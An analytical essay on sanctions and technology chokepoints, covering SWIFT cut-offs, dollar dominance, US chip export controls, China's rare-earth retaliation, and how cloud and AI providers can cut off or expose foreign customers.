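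Russia had eight years of warning that it could be cut off from SWIFT. Western politicians proposed removing it in 2014, after it annexed Crimea, but did not follow through. After the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered the removal of seven Russian banks and their Russian subsidiaries. Swift told its customers on 2 March and disconnected the banks on 12 March (Swift, 2022). The EU left Sberbank and Gazprombank off the first list to protect its own gas supply, because they handled European payments for Russian gas. This shows that a cut-off can be limited when those imposing it depend on the target. The EU removed more banks that June and again in 2025.

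The cut-off failed to coerce Russia into withdrawing from Ukraine. The governments that imposed it also wanted to make the war harder to pay for, which they could do without any concession from Russia.

### Ways around

France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to keep some trade with Iran going without sending money between Europe and Iran. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that had sold goods to Iran, and a partner organisation in Iran would match up the Iranian buyer and seller. This required trade in both directions. According to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled a set of sanctions waivers, so INSTEX had very little trade to match.

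INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 worth of blood treatment medication in March 2020. Its ten European shareholders closed it in 2023. In a statement the UK government published, Britain, France and Germany said that Iran had blocked every later deal for political reasons and that European exporters had wanted to use the channel. Both claims may be right, since Iran wanted to sell oil and had little interest in a scheme that could deliver only medicine. A new payment route also did not protect companies that could lose American customers, because secondary sanctions penalize the trade itself, however it is paid for.

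Russia and China built more lasting systems. Russia's central bank started work on SPFS, a messaging network, in 2014 and launched it in 2017. IESE Insight reports that banks inside Russia adopted it widely and that some institutions in neighbouring countries joined. China began CIPS in 2012, soon after the Iranian cut-off, and opened it in 2015. CIPS carries messages and also settles payments in renminbi, so it replaces more of the payment chain than SPFS does. Neither system can supply dollars. A Russian exporter can use them only with a buyer who will pay in roubles or renminbi, and must then find a use for that currency.

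Cipriani and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the alternatives had grown domestically but were not yet widely used across borders. The United States has tried to limit their spread abroad. In November 2024 its Treasury warned foreign banks that joining SPFS could expose them to sanctions. A network that works only domestically still has some value in a crisis, because domestic payments can continue when the foreign service stops.

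### Has the dollar lost ground?

The dollar's share of official reserves might be the first place to look for evidence that sanctions are driving countries away from the currency. The share was 56.70% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 57.18% in the first, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Central Banking's *Dollar’s share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) links the quarterly fall to a rise in euro holdings. The share has fallen by roughly two percentage points from about 59% at the end of 2021, just before Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves in the most aggressive use of financial sanctions in decades.

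Exchange rates alone cause some of the movement in the dollar's share of central bank reserves. If a central bank holds $60 billion in dollars and $40 billion worth of euros, and the euro rises by 10%, its euros are worth $44 billion and its dollar share drops from 60% to 57.7%, although it has sold nothing. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025) corrected for this in *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* and found that the apparent fall in the spring of 2025 almost disappeared. The share rose from 56.4% to 57.1% in early 2026, after the war with Iran began, according to Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month* (2026).

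Reserves may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue that governments have moved dollars from central banks to state banks and pension funds. China's state banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank. The IMF also leaves gold out of its figures for the dollar's share of reserves, so a central bank that buys gold to guard against a freeze may hardly affect them.

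Surveys suggest that more change is coming. *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reports on ninety central banks and wealth funds, more of which planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to add to them. In a separate World Gold Council survey, 74% of central banks expected the dollar's share to be lower in five years. These are plans and expectations, and none of this research separates the effect of sanctions from that of interest rates, American debt or a wish to diversify.

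The dollar gives the United States leverage more through payments than through reserves. A central bank could sell every dollar it owned, and the country's importers would still need banks in New York to pay for oil. At the end of 2020 the dollar accounted for 86% of trade finance and 39% of the value of payments sent over SWIFT, where the euro's share was 37%. The dollar's share of payments had risen to nearly half by 2025. CHIPS, a clearing system for large dollar payments, handled about 10% more money a day in the first months of 2026 than in 2025. Sanctions have given some governments a reason to stop using the dollar, but doing so is still impractical.

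### How far the comparison reaches frontier models

Network effects help keep banks in the dollar system, because a bank that leaves SWIFT loses its usual channel to more than 11,500 institutions. A ministry that changes its AI model, as the GOV.UK Chat team did, loses no comparable connections. Reddy compares frontier AI with Britain's telegraph cables before the First World War and lists network effects among the features they share. His other parallel, the enormous fixed cost of building either one, is more convincing. High fixed costs keep new suppliers out, but they don't prevent a customer from switching between existing ones.

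The difference matters most when a country tries to make a copy. Russia wrote its own messaging software in about three years but still had few foreign banks to exchange messages with, because having the software did not make banks join. An open-weight model works equally well however many people use it and, unlike a closed model, can be copied by anyone. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download for free and adapt to any language.

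ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now sufficient for most business tasks, at a fraction of the American price. Open-weight models still trail on harder work, but even there a user who loses access to a closed model can expect to recover most of the lost capability within months. A company whose supplier insists on dollars has no comparable substitute, and an Iranian bank excluded in 2018 was no nearer to a dollar account five years later. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* likewise argues that American leverage over allies will last only while the capability gap is large and the terms are credible.

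Cutting off access to an AI model is faster than disconnecting a bank from SWIFT, but so far it has been much less precise. Russian banks had ten days between SWIFT's announcement and their disconnection, and SWIFT could remove them individually because each has its own identifying code. The US government's June 2026 order required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. News Times' *No longer a fable, not a myth either* (2026) explains that the company could not quickly work out which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Like banks that drop a whole country, Anthropic cut off more people than the government had named. A threat is less believable when carrying it out would also harm American customers. If developers learn to verify who their users are, the US government will be able to aim a cut-off at one country, and the threat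 will become more believable.

Allies had a real say over SWIFT, at least until 2018, because the company was in Belgium and needed a European law to act. Sanctions can lose much of their force when important allies stay out. Cipriani and colleagues cite an estimate that financial sanctions cost apartheid South Africa less than 0.25% of its national product a year, partly because Britain and Germany, its two largest investors, did not take part. Europeans are customers of the American AI providers but have no say in running them, and the United States can switch off an American model without any ally's consent. It does, however, depend on allies for the chips that run the model.

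The United States would need China's cooperation to deny a country every strong model, and China is unlikely to give it. Farrell warned in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an issue of his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that haphazard use of American chokepoints would push other countries towards rival technology. The dollar has survived that kind of use for more than a decade because the countries that resented it had no better alternative, but users of American models already have alternatives for most of their work.

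## What semiconductor export controls show

The US government claims the right to stop an AI chip from going from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Shanghai even if it never enters the United States, unlike a dollar payment, which passes through New York, where American law plainly applies. It has used that right against China since 2022, long enough to show how a sustained denial of technology affects a rival and the countries in between.

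### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

An export control requires suppliers to get a government licence before providing a product, technology or service to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of these controls. Its power over foreign goods comes largely from the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made with such technology.

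Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI accelerator and orders 10,000 of them from TSMC. TSMC's production lines contain American machines, so the finished chip counts as a direct product of American technology. If the chip is faster than the American control list allows, TSMC needs a licence from BIS, which will usually refuse because the customer has its headquarters in China. If TSMC shipped the chips anyway, no American customs officer would see them, but BIS could forbid American companies to supply or repair the machines that TSMC needs for all its other customers.

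A separate rule normally covers foreign products when controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value, but BIS can lower that threshold to zero.

### One Dutch machine

The United States first targeted ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Their light source comes from San Diego. After American officials lobbied the Dutch government against a sale to a Chinese chipmaker, the Dutch let the export licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China.

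ASML's immersion machines, an older technology, were harder to restrict. In October 2022 BIS stopped American companies and citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, but ASML and its Japanese competitors could still sell to those factories from their home countries. American officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict these sales too. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require them for newer models of immersion machine that September.

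The Dutch list left out an older model, the NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS lowered the threshold for American parts to zero for machines of this class bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single American component was enough for ASML to need a licence from Washington. In September 2024 the Dutch government added the model to its own list, and ASML went back to applying to The Hague for licences. That December the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to many more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had similar controls.

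The Dutch government kept the right to license Dutch machines by adopting much of American policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, describes both countries as drawn in unwillingly and still resisting some American demands. Even so, the United States won a real concession from allies.

### What Nvidia may sell to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces the present system to a rule of 7 October 2022 that covered advanced chips, the computers containing them and the equipment for making them. The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. A year later BIS changed the measure to total processing performance, or TPP:

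TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16 = 15,824, above the main export-control limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

| Date | American decision | Nvidia's main AI chip for China |
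|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on speed combined with connections | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | Limit on TPP | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | None without a licence |
| July–August 2025 | Officials promise licences and ask for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of stronger chips | H200, with conditions |

BIS imposed the April 2025 ban on H20 sales to China through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that specified exports now need a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. The Cairo Review explains that supporters of the ban saw the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint, because the chip is useful for inference. Three months later the security restriction had become a bargaining tool, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the chip's return to the market as part of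 a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a laboratory must also test samples in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. A 25% tariff also applies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the overall policy erratic and warns that its changes make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

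### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies in the first tier, including Britain, Canada and Australia, could buy the chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries in the third tier, such as China and Russia, could buy none.

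Most countries, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, were in the second tier. Each faced a cap of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s. A country could raise its cap through an agreement with the US government, and suppliers could exceed it by meeting strict security standards. Companies from first-tier countries that built beyond the caps had to keep 75% of their computing power in those countries.

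The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added the first American export control on model weights, a model's trained parameters. It exempted open-weight models and applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 30,000 H100 chips a little over three months at 40% of their rated speed. Nobody could export such weights to the third tier. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the first tier could store them, in data centres that met the security standards. The control applied to copies of a model, while the June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted who could use a model.

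The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to begin. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had warned that the caps would push customers to buy cheap Chinese substitutes or build their own, weakening the American position that made the caps possible. Several allies had protested against the caps, but none had to make a concession to escape them.

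The rule had reinforced licence requirements for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and suspending it left some exporters unsure whether those requirements still applied, which the rule's critics had not intended. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirements still applied, while Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

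### Renting chips across a border

Chinese developers that could not buy H100 chips could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that this was legal because BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export, since no chip or software crossed a border.

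The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The rule still regulates the chips, but licensing now also depends on who will use them remotely. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

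"Large" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, roughly half as many chips as SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that operators must add together the TPP of data centres that share work as one system. An operator that rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two linked sites therefore provides 12.7 million TPP and exceeds the limit, although neither site does so alone.

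An operator that takes on enough Chinese customers after its chips arrive must apply for a licence itself. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat.

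BIS presents the rule as a natural extension of its controls on chip sales to Chinese companies. Its lawyers may have to defend that view, since the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested.

### Countries that had not joined the dispute

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so no unlisted country can be sure of staying off the list.

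Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need this licence if exporters file the required reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. AWS can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs for the same chips. The safest way for a middle power to get computing capacity quickly is now to let an American company own it, which deepens the dependence that a national data centre was supposed to reduce.

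BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system as possible responses. This is coercion, because BIS is using threats to demand that other states change how they enforce the law.

Malaysia complied quickly. Two days after BIS announced the rule, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the government had told operators to comply. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related entities that it suspected of diverting AI chips. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia then told data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven.

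Malaysia had much to lose, because data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States was its largest foreign investor. Dropping seven blacklisted companies was a small loss by comparison, and the US government had offered a way to avoid further penalties. Malaysia also had its own reasons to act against smuggling, and had required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. The threat probably made Malaysia act faster, but it may have acted without it.

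Malaysia's compliance does not protect it from commercial damage. A former manager of a data centre project there told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity operators have signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous estimate, and data centres with few Chinese customers face less risk. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and was discussing the details with US officials, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). More restrictions may follow. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes efforts by American lawmakers to add several to the annual defence bill.

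### Slowing China and changing its policy

China has added far less AI computing capacity than the United States since 2022. The export controls must explain some of that difference, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and nobody knows how much capacity China would have bought without the controls. Chatham House doubts that the policy will succeed but accepts that it has limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

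The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware, partly because of efficient engineering. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. Chinese developers have also benefited from renting computing power in other countries.

AI chips have also been smuggled into China. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had arrived this way during the previous year, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders can see. One company could account for many of them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

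Controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from each other. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, although Chinese factories still lack the best equipment. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than American officials had expected. SMIC made the processor using the older kind of lithography machine. Chinese factories bought many more of these machines while they could, and China's share of sales at ASML, which makes them, rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before the controls, so the controls accelerated substitution but did not start it.

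Suppliers have lost sales, but the total is hard to estimate. The Cairo Review puts the disruption to the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown. Nvidia's total sales grew from $27 billion in the year ending January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, because demand elsewhere far exceeded what it lost in China. A smaller company that depended on Chinese customers would not have had enough demand elsewhere to make up for its losses.

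The United States made no demand that China could meet when it imposed the 2022 controls, so none of this shows that it failed to coerce China. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A state can pursue that aim without winning any concession, as with the financial sanctions on Russia. China would lose access whether or not it cooperated, so *p* and *q* in the earlier inequality were equal, and China had nothing to gain by cooperating.

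### China's reply

China dominates the refining of several metals used in chips, motors and weapons. In December 2024, a day after BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony that could have military uses. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Some European car parts factories soon stopped production for lack of magnets, though their governments were not involved in the dispute.

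China went further that October with a rule much like the American one. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get Chinese approval before exporting certain goods made outside China, including components for semiconductors and AI, if they contained even traces of particular Chinese rare earths. A Dutch company exporting a machine could now need permission from the United States for its American parts and from China for the rare earths in its magnets.

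China suspended the new controls a month later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). In return, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. This is the clearest case in the dispute of one power's threat changing the other's export policy. China succeeded partly because factories use up magnets and begin to run short within weeks. It also had a specific demand and could credibly offer to restore supply.

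The truce has not removed the threat. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by only two months. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) reports that it also postponed the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. A year earlier, Pillsbury had noted that the suspension did not cover the April 2025 licence requirements and that a ban on supplying the American military remained in force.

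### A chip keeps working

When BIS restated its rule on Chinese subsidiaries in May 2026, some of those subsidiaries already had AI chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips or suppliers to stop servicing them.

If a ban stops all new chip deliveries to a country and a tenth of its working chips fail each year, 81% still work after two years, and every service that ran on them at the start can probably continue. The country falls behind mainly because others keep building. It can use those two years to smuggle chips, negotiate, retaliate or design replacements, as China has done.

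A ministry that uses a model running on its supplier's computers loses the model as soon as the supplier cuts it off, whereas a country denied new chips can keep using the ones it has. The threat of a cut-off is therefore more serious at first, but not necessarily after a year, because the ministry can switch models more easily than a country can replace Nvidia's chips.

Rented computing power falls between these cases. The Chinese companies using data centres in Malaysia received about three months' notice in November. When that period ends, the Malaysian operators will still own working chips that they can rent to someone else. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Chatham House discusses, would require companies to verify that exported chips stay in authorised places. Verification would make smuggling harder, but it would not enable anyone to switch off a chip.

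## Cloud platforms: cutting off service and reaching data

The US government cannot switch off a chip that is already in a foreign data centre, but the cloud company that runs the data centre can stop a customer from using it. The company also stores the customer's files. A state with authority over the company may therefore be able to both cut off the customer's service (the chokepoint effect) and obtain its data (the panopticon effect). The November 2026 rule on remote access covers Chinese companies that rent chips. Other customers have lost service because of sanctions or under the terms of their contracts.

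### What the provider still controls

Suppose a Polish ministry rents computing from an American company's data centre near Warsaw, and its staff sign in through the company's identity system. If the company disables their accounts, nobody at the ministry can open its files, even though they are stored only a few kilometres away. The company usually encrypts the files as well, and withholding the encryption key has the same effect.

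Losing updates and technical support would affect the ministry more slowly than losing a closed model, which would stop working at once. The platform would keep running, but newly discovered security flaws would stay open.

Many AI services do not run in the customer's country. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, said customers of its Azure cloud could choose from about 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from within Britain.

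A local data centre still has advantages. Local courts have authority over the people who run it, and it can keep working if an undersea cable breaks. Milward also pointed to Azure Local, a version of the platform that can handle some kinds of work for a time while disconnected.

He argued that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that buys so much American technology. The committee's chair replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. The prospect of losing sales is a weak safeguard, since the US government accepted such losses when it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China.

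### One email account, then a whole court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on court officials over its investigations of the United States and Israel, starting with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order generally bars Americans and American companies from dealing with anyone sanctioned, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Violators risk up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

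That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout the "process that resulted in the disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the court itself. In February 2026, Milward went further and told British MPs that the court had made the decision. Microsoft then apologised for an inaccuracy in his evidence and asked to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

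It is still unclear who disabled the account. The answer may not matter much, because an American company could not safely keep serving Khan, and the court could not force it to.

The court began to prepare for more US sanctions. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. By September 2026 it had switched and had paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted the payroll, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). The prosecutors' evidence systems are harder to replace. The prosecutors analyse evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year contract signed in 2022, and store it with a company in Boston.

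On 9 October 2026 the United States put the entire International Criminal Court on its sanctions list. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that American companies had six months to end their business with the court. The immediate effect on technology may be smaller than the deadline suggests, because information technology services have a separate exemption, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

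The State Department said a 180-day licence for the court's essential operations would give member countries time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. This is coercion, because it combines a demand with a deadline in early April 2027. The court refused at the time to change course, and eight governments, including those of Britain, Germany and Japan, objected.

The EU could respond to US sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) with its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions. Euronews' *US sanctions threaten ICC's survival, MEPs warn Brussels* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament from several parties want the EU to use it to defend the court. The statute would apply to Microsoft's European subsidiaries, but it could not shield their parent company from American prosecutors. The EU used the statute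 in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

### An Indian refinery and an Israeli army unit

Foreign laws can also interrupt an American cloud service. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of it, as WorldECR (2025) explains. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, whose employees lost access to email, Teams meetings and company data.

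Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to restore the services, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract based on its own reading of European law. Meanwhile, it used Rediff, an Indian email provider. The court issued notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored all the services two days later, before the hearing, so no judge decided whether the suspension was lawful. The EU sanctions were still in force, which suggests that they had never clearly required Microsoft to suspend service. Microsoft may have been avoiding a risk, like the banks that turn away legal customers.

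The refinery cut production that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The loss of ships did more damage than the disruption from a few days without office software.

Going to court worked for Nayara partly because no US law prohibited Microsoft from providing the service. If a US order had forbidden it, Microsoft would have had to choose between disobeying an Indian judge's order and risking criminal penalties in the United States.

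In 2025, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military unit's cloud storage and AI services because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. No government had ordered it to do so. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September, Smith told Microsoft's staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

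There is no sign that Microsoft restored the services to Unit 8200. The unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. A customer that can switch to a competitor has little reason to change its conduct.

Microsoft says that during the review it used its own financial statements, emails and other business records, and did not look at the unit's files. Even a provider that cannot read a customer's data may therefore learn a good deal from what the customer buys.

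### What an American warrant can reach

In 2013 American prosecutors investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that the warrant had no force outside the United States, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whichever country the data is stored in. The law can also apply to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States.

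To get the contents of emails or files, investigators need a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. They can get some account records, such as a customer's name and sign-in times, on weaker grounds. They serve the warrant on the provider, and a judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer. The act lets the provider ask a judge to cancel the warrant if the customer is foreign and complying would break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States, such as Britain, whose agreement took effect in 2022.

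*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) argues that the act has brought American companies' servers everywhere within reach of US security interests. The act does apply wherever the servers are, but its powers are narrower than this suggests. A warrant covers particular accounts in a criminal investigation and does not let an agency collect all of a ministry's traffic. A foreign ministry probably has more to fear from section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which American agencies have relied on for intelligence on foreigners. Under section 702, a special court approves the rules of a programme but not each foreign target.

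Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He added that this had never happened. Milward told British MPs that Microsoft would defend government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". Winning in court may not be enough, however. Microsoft fought the Dublin case for more than four years and won on appeal, but Congress then changed the law.

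### What encryption hides

Encryption can prevent investigators from reading data, depending on who controls the key. If the provider has the key, it can decrypt the files and hand them over. Many customers create their own keys but store them in the provider's key service, which gives less protection than it seems to because the provider's software still uses the keys. A ministry is safer if it keeps the key on its own hardware, so that the provider has to request each use and the ministry can refuse. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to design their systems so that they can decrypt everything.

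Encrypting data so that the cloud provider cannot read it works for stored files but not for most AI services. Claude cannot answer an encrypted question, so a question to GOV.UK Chat must be readable on Amazon's machines while Claude generates the reply. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor. This makes it much harder for the provider's staff to read the data, but the customer then has to trust the chip's designer, usually an American company.

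Holding the key also doesn't keep a service running. A ministry locked out of its account can't download its files, even if it has the key to them. To keep working, it needs a recent copy of the data stored somewhere else and software that can open it.

### Clouds sold as sovereign

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about American law. The label covers very different arrangements.

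| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Keys for stored files | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud in Europe | American company | The company's staff, in several countries | Provider or customer | The company |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | European staff under a European board | Provider or customer | Amazon |
| S3NS, which runs Google's technology in France | Thales, a French defence company, has control | S3NS | S3NS or customer | Google, after checks by S3NS |
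| openDesk on a European company's servers | European company | That company or the customer | That company or the customer | German-led open-source project |

Froman suggests in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that Amazon's European sovereign cloud may be as close as American allies get to digital sovereignty. Amazon says the service can run without any connection to the rest of the company, and that its European staff could get a copy of the source code in an emergency. These measures would help if service were cut off, but they offer less protection against a warrant, because an American judge could still order the parent company to produce data held by its subsidiary. European staff might refuse, citing European law, but no court has decided whether their refusal would protect Amazon.

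French ownership gives S3NS better legal protection. S3NS holds France's security certificate for sensitive cloud services, which limits any single non-EU shareholder to 24% and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%. But S3NS depends on Google for new software. If the US government banned Google from supplying it, S3NS could keep running the last version it received, but it would soon need security fixes that Google could no longer send.

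*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, by Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), warns that companies that sell sovereignty get to define it. The paper compares their contracts with the concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies offer to supply one. The warning applies best to companies that advertise only the location of their servers, which doesn't protect customers from an American warrant or from an American decision to cut off service.

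A sovereign cloud also cannot guarantee access to a closed model. Anthropic's withdrawal in June covered every AWS region, so to keep working, a government would have needed a fallback that no American company could withdraw.

### Armed forces as customers

An army at war has less time to change suppliers than a ministry does. In early March 2025, days after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. The American company Maxar then suspended Ukrainian users' access to satellite images supplied through a US government programme. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed the same day to resume sharing intelligence. This is probably the clearest case of a state winning a concession by withholding a digital service, though the United States had also stopped weapons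 deliveries, which may have mattered more.

Gupta recounts that during the 2026 war with Iran, another imagery company, Planet Labs, withheld images of Iran and the surrounding region at the White House's request. This looks like a security restriction, since the White House demanded nothing from the customers who lost access. Sometimes the company alone decides, as in 2022, when Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships off Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had chosen not to activate his Starlink satellite service there.

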